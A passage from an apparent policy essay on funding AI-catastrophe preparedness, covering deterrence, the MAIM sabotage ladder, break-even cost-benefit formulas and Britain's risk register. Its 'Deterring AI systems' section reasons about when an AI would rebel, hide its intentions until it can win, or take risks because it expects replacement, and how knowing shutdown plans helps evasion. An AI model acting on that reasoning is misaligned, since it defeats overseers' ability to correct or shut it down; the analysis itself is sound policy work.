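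If one bank hardens its systems, gangs may attack another. In the formula, *w* includes the value of that next-best target. When Britain required steering locks only on new cars from 1971, thieves turned to older ones. West Germany had required the locks on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and thefts fell sharply. In 1993 the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors at airports had reduced hijackings, but that terrorists had taken up other kinds of attack, including other ways of seizing hostages.

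Ransomware shows that attackers may also make up for smaller gains by attacking more often. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. More victims were refusing to pay, partly because they could restore their own files. Yet the gangs' websites listed more victims in 2024 than in any earlier year. Preparedness made the crime less profitable but, at least at first, did not make it rarer. AI could strengthen this tendency by making each attempt cheaper.

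A hostile state may, for example, want to be able to black out an enemy's cities at the start of a war. If engineers can restore power in hours, the blackout is less useful and the state has less reason to prepare one. But it may still try if an attempt takes few resources.

Governments also threaten to punish attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that nobody has taken down the US power grid. That is consistent with deterrence, but also with rivals having had no reason to attack the grid so far. The Cold War evidence has the same problem.

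Deterrence is least promising against terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible, because they may not fear punishment and may settle for a smaller attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping dangerous capabilities out of terrorists' hands rather than relying on deterrence. They would track advanced AI chips, guard the files that contain the most capable models, and build safeguards against misuse into AI services. They favor this approach partly because they think attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on infrastructure. If they are right, hardening would fail Nitze's test.

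Hardening a target deters attacks only under three conditions. Attackers must weigh their options and be able to see that the target is hardened. Protection must be broad enough that they cannot easily switch to another target. The defences must also cost less than the ways around them. Where any of these conditions is missing, a planner should justify the hardening by the damage it prevents and treat any fall in attacks as an extra benefit.

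### States racing to build dominant AI

Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter governments from trying to dominate their rivals with superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If such a project succeeded, rivals might be at the winner's mercy, and if its builders lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rival states to sabotage the project before it is finished. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

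A state would escalate its sabotage of a rival's AI project in steps. Spies would first learn what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers might then quietly spoil the training of a model, for example by corrupting its data. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then attack the building with missiles, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI.

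The comparison with nuclear retaliation is a little misleading. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that MAIM works by pre-emption, since the saboteur acts before the project succeeds rather than after being attacked. This makes it mainly a form of denial, though the defender denies success by attacking the project rather than by protecting itself. The last step on the ladder, threats against other things the state values, is closer to punishment.

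Hardening data centres could also undermine MAIM. If a state tried to bury its data centres beyond the reach of sabotage, its rivals might attack while they could still stop it. Critics of shelters made much the same argument. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend an understanding that no state will try, which they compare to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. They also think that burying data centres would be impractical, because building underground takes three to five times as long. Planners should therefore distinguish between spending to protect the public and spending to protect the AI project. Backup power for hospitals protects the public if someone attacks a data centre's power station and does little to shield the project, whereas a bunker for the project itself could alarm a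 rival.

Critics have attacked the proposal at several points:

- **The threat may not change the decision.** Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state which stops its programme loses it, just as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well carry on.
- **Rivals may not see enough.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, warns that a government might mistake chips bought for ordinary cloud computing for a bid for dominance. It might also miss a real one, since progress can come from better algorithms that satellites cannot see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that it had built cheaply.
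- **There may be no time to act.** David Abecassis argues that once AI systems do AI research on their own, they might reach superintelligence in days or weeks.
- **The comparison with nuclear weapons may fail.** Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is sceptical of the whole scheme. With Oscar Delaney he doubts that one state could get far enough ahead to dominate, and that states could reliably retaliate or identify who had sabotaged them.

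Hendrycks and Khoja answer the last point well, at least on retaliation. A saboteur who stops a project has succeeded whether or not anyone knows who did it. On timing, they say that most forecasts give months or years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if necessary. They reply to Arnold that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal includes inspections to improve it. This is fair, but it shows only that MAIM did not create the problem. AI Frontiers points out that some of the inspection tools do not exist yet. Until they do, a frightened government may think it safer to attack early than to wait for better information.

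Rehman's objection is the hardest to answer. Stopping saves the cost of the project, so the two outcomes are not quite equal, but the saving may be tiny compared with the value of dominance. Suppose leaders value dominance at 100 times what the project costs. Going ahead is then worthwhile if their chance of success is above 1 in 100, so sabotage would have to work more than 99 times in 100 to deter them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pressure would still be useful because it could steer a state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research, and a state that pressed on would reveal its intentions. That is a reasonable case for using MAIM to slow a rival down, but stopping a determined one would probably require the harshest punishment on the escalation ladder, which would risk war.

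MAIM therefore depends on rivals who can see each other's projects in time, can reliably disable them, and believe each other's threats. It also needs cautious leaders to control the chips, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Even if these conditions hold, very little of what MAIM requires is emergency preparedness. The exceptions are mostly precautions against the sabotage, such as placing large data centres far from cities.

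### Deterring AI systems

The third candidate for deterrence is an AI system that might try to take control. Gruetzemacher argues that preparation would make such an attempt harder to plan. This is deterrence by denial, because if engineers close off the easiest routes to permanent control, the system has to rely on methods that may fail, such as persuading people to help it.

His second argument resembles Kahn's about Europe. The threat to cut off power or networks deters an AI system only if officials would carry it out. Reserves of food and medicine make officials more willing to order a shutdown, which makes the threat more credible. The spending is still useful if deterrence fails, because people would need the reserves during the shutdown.

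Preparation deters an AI system only if the system has goals that it plans for, learns about the defences, judges that a rebellion would probably fail, and has something to gain by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful rebellion would achieve everything the system aims at, and that preparation cuts its chance of success from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. If the system expects to achieve a fifth of its aims by continuing to work under human control, the preparation changes its better option from rebelling to cooperating. But if it expects its developer to replace it next week with a model that has different aims, waiting gains it nothing, and even a 5 per cent chance is better. Gruetzemacher likewise warns that systems which expect to be replaced may take significant risks.

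Officials must also decide how much to reveal about their defences. A deterrent works only if the other side knows about it, but a system that knows exactly how officials plan to shut it down can prepare to evade them. One compromise is to let systems learn that the defences are strong while keeping the details secret. Even then, a system that cannot win now might hide its intentions until it can. Deterrence would still have given people time, which is useful if they use it to find out what the system is trying to do.

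Gruetzemacher does not test whether any AI system changes its behaviour in response to national preparations. Researchers could test part of the argument by giving models simulated opportunities to escape and varying the strength of the defences described to them. However, a model might suspect that the test was not real, and its responses would be weak evidence of how more capable successors would behave. For now, deterrence of AI systems is too speculative to justify a budget by itself, but it is a reason to prefer reserves and shutdown plans that a government can already justify on other grounds.

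### Accidents

None of these arguments covers accidents, because nobody chooses to cause one. If trading systems react to each other and crash a market, no attacker has compared *s* × *G* − *c* with *w*, so no threat or hardened target could have changed the result. Gruetzemacher limits his deterrence argument to systems that intentionally work against human control.

People whose choices make accidents more likely can still respond to incentives. A developer may test more carefully if it has to pay for the damage, and a government may abandon a reckless project if it expects sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore hope that MAIM would prevent many losses of control. But it would deter only the decision to run the project. Once a government has gone ahead, a rival's watching doesn't make a fault in the system less likely, and fear of sabotage may make one more likely if it causes the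 developers to hurry.

A backup power supply that works in both attacks and accidents reduces the damage from both, but planners can count deterrence as a benefit only for attacks. If most catastrophic AI failures would be accidental, planners have to justify preparation almost entirely by the damage it would prevent.

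## Working out how much to spend

A finance ministry that accepts the case for insurance or deterrence still has to decide how much to spend. Governments usually do this with cost-benefit analysis, which compares what a programme costs with what it would save. The standard method requires the probability of the disaster, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that for a catastrophic AI failure. Analysts can instead calculate how likely the disaster would have to be for the programme to pay for itself.

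### The break-even probability

Let *C* be the yearly cost of a programme and *L* the loss from the disaster it prepares for. If the disaster happens, the programme reduces the loss by a fraction *r*, which saves *r* × *L*. With a yearly probability *p* of disaster, the average saving is *p* × *r* × *L* a year, so the programme is worth its cost when

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

The break-even probability is the programme's annual cost divided by the loss it would prevent if a failure occurred. Suppose a government spends $1 billion a year on response teams, backup communications and drills. It expects an AI failure to cost $1 trillion and the programme to cut that loss by 5 per cent, or $50 billion. The break-even probability is then 1/50, or 2 per cent a year. An official who puts the risk at 3 per cent and another who puts it at 30 per cent should both vote for the programme. If officials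 cannot agree on whether the risk is above the threshold, they need methods that do not rely on probabilities.

The formula compares averages, so it ignores risk aversion. A country that would pay more than the average saving to avoid a ruinous year, as the household with sprinklers did, should accept a somewhat lower threshold. *C* has to include every cost. A stockpile that costs $5 billion and lasts ten years costs $500 million a year, plus storage and interest.

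Smaller failures justify such a programme only if they are frequent. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to fix them by hand. Jackson cites estimates of more than $5 billion in costs to American firms and about $13 billion worldwide. The $1 billion programme would save those American firms about $250 million in an outage of that size, so it would break even only if there were four such outages a year.

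The most uncertain input is usually *r*. If the programme cuts the $1 trillion loss by only 0.5 per cent, the threshold rises from 2 per cent to 20 per cent. If it cuts the loss by 50 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent. Since most response measures for AI are untested, an honest planner might have to report that whole range.

### Putting a value on deaths

Governments use the value of a statistical life to convert the deaths a disaster would cause into money. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American agencies infer this value mainly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs.

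The federal government generally uses a figure of $10 million, according to Gilson (2026) in an article for Stanford's business school. Individual agencies' figures differ. The Department of Transportation, for example, used $11.8 million for 2021 and $13.7 million for 2024.

At $10 million per death, one million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion. If the $1 billion programme saves 5 per cent of those lives, it saves 50,000 people, a benefit worth $500 billion. It then breaks even if the probability of the catastrophe is 0.2 per cent a year, or 1 in 500. Using the Department of Transportation's 2024 figure instead of $10 million lowers the threshold to about 0.15 per cent.

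| Failure | Loss | Saving from a 5 per cent cut | Break-even for $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outage like CrowdStrike's, US firms only | $5 billion | $250 million | Four a year |
| Economic damage of $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $50 billion | 2 per cent a year |
| One million deaths | $10 trillion | $500 billion | 0.2 per cent a year |

When a disaster could kill millions, the cost of the programme hardly affects whether it is worth funding. Kennedy's shelter request of $207.6 million would be roughly $2.3 billion in today's money. McNamara claimed that the shelters would save at least 10 million lives, which would be valued at $100 trillion today. On those figures, the benefits would have matched the cost if the chance of nuclear war was about 1 in 40,000 a year. If McNamara had overstated the lives saved a hundredfold, a chance of about 1 in 400 a year would still have justified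 the request. Critics who thought shelters a waste of money therefore had to argue that they would save almost nobody, as many did.

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about small risks, and it isn't meaningful for large ones. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Valuing all 330 million Americans at $10 million each gives $3,300 trillion, more than 100 times what the country produces in a year. An estimate of what people would pay to avoid a large risk of extinction has to account for how much poorer the payment would make them.

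### Failures that no response can repair

In an unrecoverable failure, *r* is zero, so the break-even formula divides by zero and no probability is high enough to justify the spending. A response programme's value has to come from helping in recoverable failures, or from making an unrecoverable failure less likely once AI systems have escaped.

Both kinds of value fit into one formula. As before, let *p* be the yearly chance that AI systems escape control, *q* the chance that an escape proves unrecoverable, and *R* and *U* the losses from a recoverable and an unrecoverable failure. Let *d* be the amount by which the programme lowers *q*. The programme is worth its cost when

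*p* × [(1 − *q*) × *r* × *R* + *d* × (*U* − (1 − *r*) × *R*)] > *C*.

The first term in the brackets is the damage avoided in failures that people would have recovered from anyway. The second is the gain from turning some unrecoverable failures into recoverable ones.

For the same $1 billion programme, *R* is $1 trillion and *r* is 5 per cent. If *q* is 1 in 5 and the programme doesn't change it, the programme saves $40 billion per escape on average, because it is useless in a fifth of escapes. The break-even probability rises from 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent. If an unrecoverable failure costs $100 trillion and the programme lowers *q* by one percentage point, the average saving rises by about $990 billion and the break-even probability falls to roughly 1 in 1,000.

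A change of one percentage point in the odds is worth about 25 times as much as the 5 per cent cut in ordinary damage. The second term is therefore tempting to anyone who wants a programme approved, because a claim of one percentage point is hard to disprove. Ministers should ask for the reasoning behind it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may be ineffective if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A shutdown team that needs three days to act lowers *q* only for escapes that take longer than three days to become permanent.

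### What prevention might be worth

The best-known estimates of how much to spend on catastrophic AI risk are mostly about prevention, so they don't justify a budget for emergency response.

Two RAND studies use break-even reasoning. In a 2025 report, Jackson and David Frelinger examined what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs, according to RAND. The second study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026), considers a major national investment in research on making AI trustworthy. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), it examines whether the investment could be justified across various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

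Research of this kind lowers *p*, so its break-even point is a change in probability. Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion (an invented figure). To break even against a loss of $1 trillion, it must lower the chance of that loss by a total of one percentage point over the years in which its results stay useful. Against one million deaths, a tenth of a percentage point is enough. These thresholds follow from the formula and are not RAND's findings. They would be lower if more trustworthy AI also proved more useful to the firms that adopt it.

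A much larger figure comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, which uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount, but many AI experts think the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade is at least 0.3 per cent.

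In Jones's model, humanity faces a single chance of extinction at the end of a period, normally ten years. The risk is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of money can remove more than half. Each person values their remaining life at $10 million, about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. Jones then solves for the share of GDP at which a little more safety is worth exactly the consumption people give up for it.

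| Change to the baseline | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also value a future population as large as today's | 29.5% |

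The share of GDP worth spending falls when spending does little to reduce the risk, and also when it works so well that less is enough. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including an extinction risk between zero and 2 per cent. The average share was 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the third where it was zero, the risk was tiny or the money achieved little. When he let the risk go as high as 10 per cent, the average share rose to 20.7 per cent. Gilson points out that 1 per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

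These percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. At the baseline, spending 15.8 per cent for ten years lowers the extinction risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones puts consumption at $56,000 a person, so the programme costs each person about $88,000. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The gap seems to arise because the March 2025 version of the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one.

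If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar of baseline spending buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile once the extinction risk passes about 2.4 per cent, and at 5 per cent the same calculation gives roughly 8 per cent of GDP. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, though these estimates were not limited to the next decade. A risk of a few per cent can therefore still justify enormous spending if the spending is effective, as Jones concludes, but the claim that at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in most scenarios is much less secure.

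In the model, all spending goes toward making extinction less likely. It excludes spending on response because a response plan would achieve nothing if everyone were dead.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar figure using a different method. They compare a future in which advanced AI may destroy humanity with one in which it is certainly safe but people give up part of their consumption every year for ever. Even if the risk is about 1 per cent, the low estimate they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, people should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of their consumption to eliminate it. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth far less, so the figure shows how much is at stake but can't serve as a budget.

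### How far ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes

Some of the case for preventing catastrophes rests on longtermism, the view that making the far future go well deserves great weight because so many people might live in it. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify spending on prevention without longtermism. They also think longtermism would justify too much, since a government that gave full weight to every possible future person would accept almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters would vote it out.

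They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people and, from published estimates, put the chance of one from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at about 1.85 per cent over a decade. They then propose a set of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgement, lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit works out as follows:

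1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so a cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The measures therefore pass the cost-benefit test, even though every assumption about money is deliberately harsh. With Shulman and Thornley's preferred inputs, including a 0.5-point cut in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

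The result depends on the size of that cut in probability. By their own harsh calculation, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points. They defend 0.1 by imagining many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the claim rests on judgement rather than measurement.

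The result is also mostly about pandemics. Of about $320 billion in itemised costs, some $300 billion is for biological threats, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. Much of that is preparedness, because it limits an outbreak after it has begun. Up to $10 billion is for AI safety research and governance, all of which is prevention.

They also have an argument for spending on pandemics that doesn't depend on the one-in-a-thousand claim. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures cost. No one can yet make the same argument for catastrophic AI failures, because there is no record of how often they happen. Planners can still use it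 for measures that would also help in a pandemic or a cyberattack.

Refuges, which are well-equipped shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild, need a separate justification. They fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because they would save so few of the people alive today. Their main benefit is to let humanity recover from a disaster that might otherwise have caused extinction, and most of the people who would gain from this have not been born.

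Shulman and Thornley propose counting what citizens would pay for the sake of their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice did this when it assessed rules on access for disabled people, counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. The $5 is an illustration, so a government relying on this argument would first have to find out what its citizens would pay.

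### When the worst cases swamp the calculation

All these calculations assume that the average loss is finite. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued, in work on climate change, that it may not be. He called his result the dismal theorem.

An example shows how an average loss can grow without limit. Suppose the yearly chance of losing at least $1 trillion is 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least $10 trillion is 1 in 1,000, the chance of losing at least $100 trillion is 1 in 10,000, and so on. Losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion then add about $23 billion to the average yearly loss. Losses between $10 trillion and $100 trillion add another $23 billion, since they are ten times as large and ten times as rare. Every further step adds the same amount, so the total has no limit. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. If losses ten times as large were instead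 100 times as rare, each step would add much less than the one before, and the total would level off at about $20 billion.

Nobody can lose more money than there is, but Weitzman's argument was about welfare, which has no lower limit in the usual economic models. If each halving of consumption hurts equally, the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman then showed that fat tails are hard to avoid. Analysts must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and their uncertainty about that spread makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. If welfare has no lower limit and the tails are fat, a society should be willing to give up almost everything now to secure a little more consumption in the worst case.

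William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. If the analyst sets any limit on how low welfare can fall, even at extinction, the average harm is finite. He also pointed out that people don't behave as the theorem requires. They accept tiny chances of extinction, for example from asteroids, without spending all they have to eliminate them.

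Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from a choice in the model. But the floor is also a choice, and Weitzman could fairly answer that when the tail is fat, the result depends heavily on where the floor is set. An official who values extinction at $100 trillion will get a break-even probability 30 times higher than one who values it at $3,000 trillion.

The theorem is a problem for preparedness budgets because the threshold, *C* / (*r* × *L*), shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. Every programme with any effect then passes the test, including foolish ones, so the test cannot help a ministry choose between them. Planners can limit the problem by calculating the threshold twice, with and without the worst cases. If a response programme passes only when the worst cases are included, its sponsors have to show that it would work in those cases, where *r* is most likely to be zero.

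### Several catastrophes at once

A government also faces pandemics, nuclear war and solar storms, and it can badly misjudge its spending if it applies the break-even test to each danger separately. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that removing all of the dangers may be a mistake even if removing each one on its own is worth more than it costs.

Invented numbers can illustrate their model. Suppose a society faces two dangers. It would give up half its consumption for ever to be rid of either one, and getting rid of either would cost 40 per cent, so removing either one alone is worth the cost. Because the society would give up half, removing one danger must double the value of its remaining consumption. With the risk aversion Jones assumes, removing both triples that value. The gain is less than fourfold because a society that has escaped the first danger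 is better off in future, so the second would hurt it less.

| Dangers removed | Consumption left | Value of each unit, with added safety | Overall welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| One | 60% | 2 | 1.20 |
| Both | 36% | 3 | 1.08 |

The society should pay to remove one of the two identical dangers and live with the other. Removing the first leaves it poorer, so giving up a second 40 per cent would hurt more than giving up the first did.

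This is a serious problem for estimates as large as Jones's. If economists separately justified spending 16 per cent of GDP on AI, 10 per cent on pandemics and 10 per cent on nuclear war, nobody could simply add the three figures together. The problem matters much less for a $1 billion programme, which costs about 0.003 per cent of American GDP and does not make the country noticeably poorer.

Looking at one danger at a time can also lead officials to reject small programmes that are worthwhile. Suppose a reserve of food and medicine costs $1 billion a year and would save $50 billion in any long national shutdown. It breaks even if the yearly chance of such a shutdown is 2 per cent. If that chance is 0.5 per cent from an AI failure, 1 per cent from a solar storm and 1 per cent from a cyberattack, no single danger justifies the reserve, but the combined chance of about 2.5 per cent does. Someone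 planning for AI failures who shares the reserve with other emergency services needs to justify only part of its cost.

### Dividing the money between prevention and response

Someone who expects most of the harm to come from unrecoverable failures can make a good case for putting the whole budget into prevention. Prevention avoids the entire loss, while a response avoids part of it at best. Response measures may fail against a capable system, and those that cut off power or networks have severe side effects. Money spent on reserves is also unavailable for safety research.

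The case for spending on both prevention and response begins with the expectation that prevention will occasionally fail. Perrow argues that some accidents are inevitable, and governments may also be unable to keep dangerous AI in a few careful hands. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of dangerous AI but may not contain it permanently. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and calls for society to reduce the harm that a given AI capability does once it has spread. Neither argument proves that money for response is well spent, since a response may fail too.

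Diminishing returns are a better reason to divide the money between prevention and response. The average yearly loss is *p* multiplied by the average loss per escape. Prevention lowers *p*, and response lowers the loss per escape. Because the two are multiplied, a 10 per cent cut in either has the same effect, so the next billion should go wherever it buys the larger percentage cut.

Suppose a government has $3 billion to spend. The first billion spent on prevention lowers *p* by 20 per cent, the second lowers what remains by 10 per cent and the third by 5 per cent, because the government funds the best projects first. The first billion spent on response lowers the loss per escape by 12 per cent. Spending all $3 billion on prevention leaves 68 per cent of the original expected loss, while moving the last billion to response leaves 63 per cent. But if that billion lowered the loss per escape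 by only 3 per cent, it would be better to spend everything on prevention.

The probability of disaster does not affect that comparison. People who disagree about how likely catastrophe is should also disagree about the size of the budget, but if they agree on what each measure achieves, they should divide it in the same way. Success on one side still reduces how much risk the other can remove. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a 1 per cent risk that either of two measures would halve. Whichever measure is used first removes half a percentage point, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

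The comparison assumes that prevention leaves the loss per escape unchanged, which might be wrong. If better safeguards stop the less capable systems but miss the most capable ones, escapes will be rarer but harder to contain.

Nobody has measured either percentage. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, found the effectiveness of legal and policy measures so uncertain that they asked 24 American experts to judge which were most promising. Those measures were for prevention, which researchers have studied for longer than emergency planning.

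On the earlier figures, the number that would matter most for response is *q*, the chance that an escape is unrecoverable. With *R* at $1 trillion, *U* at $100 trillion and *q* at 1 in 5, the average loss per escape is $20.8 trillion, nearly all of it from unrecoverable cases. Halving the damage in every recoverable failure would lower that average by only 2 per cent. Lowering *q* from 20 per cent to 19 per cent would lower it by almost 5 per cent, about as much as the third billion dollars spent on prevention in the example.

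So the division depends mainly on how much the first $1 billion of response spending would lower the chance that an escape becomes permanent. On these invented figures, a reduction of a little over one percentage point is enough to give response a share of the $3 billion. Estimating the reduction would require comparing how quickly officials could detect an escape and shut the system down with how quickly the system could put itself beyond their reach. A planner who thinks unrecoverable failures very unlikely should look instead at *r*, where a 5 per cent cut in the damage would also be enough to give response a share.

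## Choosing which failures and capabilities to prepare for

No government can write a separate plan for every way AI might fail, so planners have to choose what to prepare for. Governments can use national risk registers to rank dangers by likelihood and potential harm, then prepare for those near the top. Alternatively, planners can imagine many emergencies, work out what the government would need to be able to do in each, and pay for the capabilities that prove most useful across all of them.

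### How Britain ranks its risks

Britain keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it. The latest public edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July. It covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes, and then give it two scores.

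| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The likelihood score covers a five-year period for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. The impact score reflects the most severe effects across seven kinds of harm, including those to people, the economy and essential services. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

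According to a government document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year to be scored at all. An attack could also qualify if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out, and that Britain was vulnerable.

This method works well for floods, because decades of river records give a reasonable estimate of likelihood and local planners can compare flooding with heatwaves on a single scale. It works less well for catastrophes, because they all get the same impact score. The 2023 edition rated any scenario with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons*. Suppose two scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening within five years, but one would kill 2,000 people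 and the other 20 million. Officials would give both the same likelihood and impact scores, although the expected number of deaths is two in the first case and 20,000 in the second.

The likelihood floor works poorly when a danger can take many forms. If an AI emergency could happen in 50 distinct ways, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance a year, none of them would meet the floor, although the chance of at least one happening in a given year would be about 1 in 4,000.

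### Where AI sits in the register

The likelihood floor is probably not what keeps AI failures out of the scoring. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm over five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 AI risks, assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual. Ten per cent over five years is about 2 per cent a year, which is about 2,000 times the floor.

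In those figures, "catastrophic" could mean a loss of more than $100 billion without mass deaths. According to the survey's website, from MIT FutureTech, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, and the results are averages. A few very worried experts could therefore have raised them. But even if the estimates were a hundred times too high, they would still be well above the floor.

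AI failures are missing mainly because the government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It classes climate change and antimicrobial resistance the same way. The two scores are for acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* assesses 26 chronic risks by another method.

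In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include loss of control. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that those scenarios were on a separate list kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The chronic label fits a slow decline in jobs or trust, but not an AI system that escapes and copies itself abroad within two days. Officials must consider how AI could worsen acute risks, and the 2026 register has new entries for large IT failures and for cyberattacks on data infrastructure. If an escaped system caused one of these, officials would have a plan for the effects, but not necessarily one for stopping the system.

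### Preparing for influenza and getting COVID-19

Britain has already seen what can happen when a government plans around its top-ranked risk. Chapter 2 of the UK government's 2015 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* warned that pandemic influenza might infect half the population and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It estimated that a new infectious disease would infect about 2,000 people and kill about 100. Its example was SARS, a coronavirus that spread mostly from people who were already visibly ill.

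In a January 2023 debate, a member of the House of Lords recalled officials' advice that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths (Parallel Parliament, 2023). By the time of the debate, COVID-19 had killed some 211,000 people in Britain.

Officials had rightly judged that a pandemic was likely and had given it the highest priority, but Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government virtually abandoned its only strategy, written in 2011 for influenza, as soon as COVID-19 arrived. The strategy gave too little attention to preventing the spread of disease or to the social and economic harm the response could cause. Most damagingly, Britain had no system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly.

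That system would have been useful against many diseases, but it mattered less to anyone who expected influenza, which spreads so fast that contact tracing struggles to keep up. Planners who rank whole scenarios can easily overlook such a capability, because it may not be the best response to any of the top-ranked scenarios.

Besides the ranking, Hallett blamed an overly complex system of responsible bodies, groupthink among advisers and a failure to learn from earlier exercises. A better method of choosing priorities would not have fixed any of these other problems.

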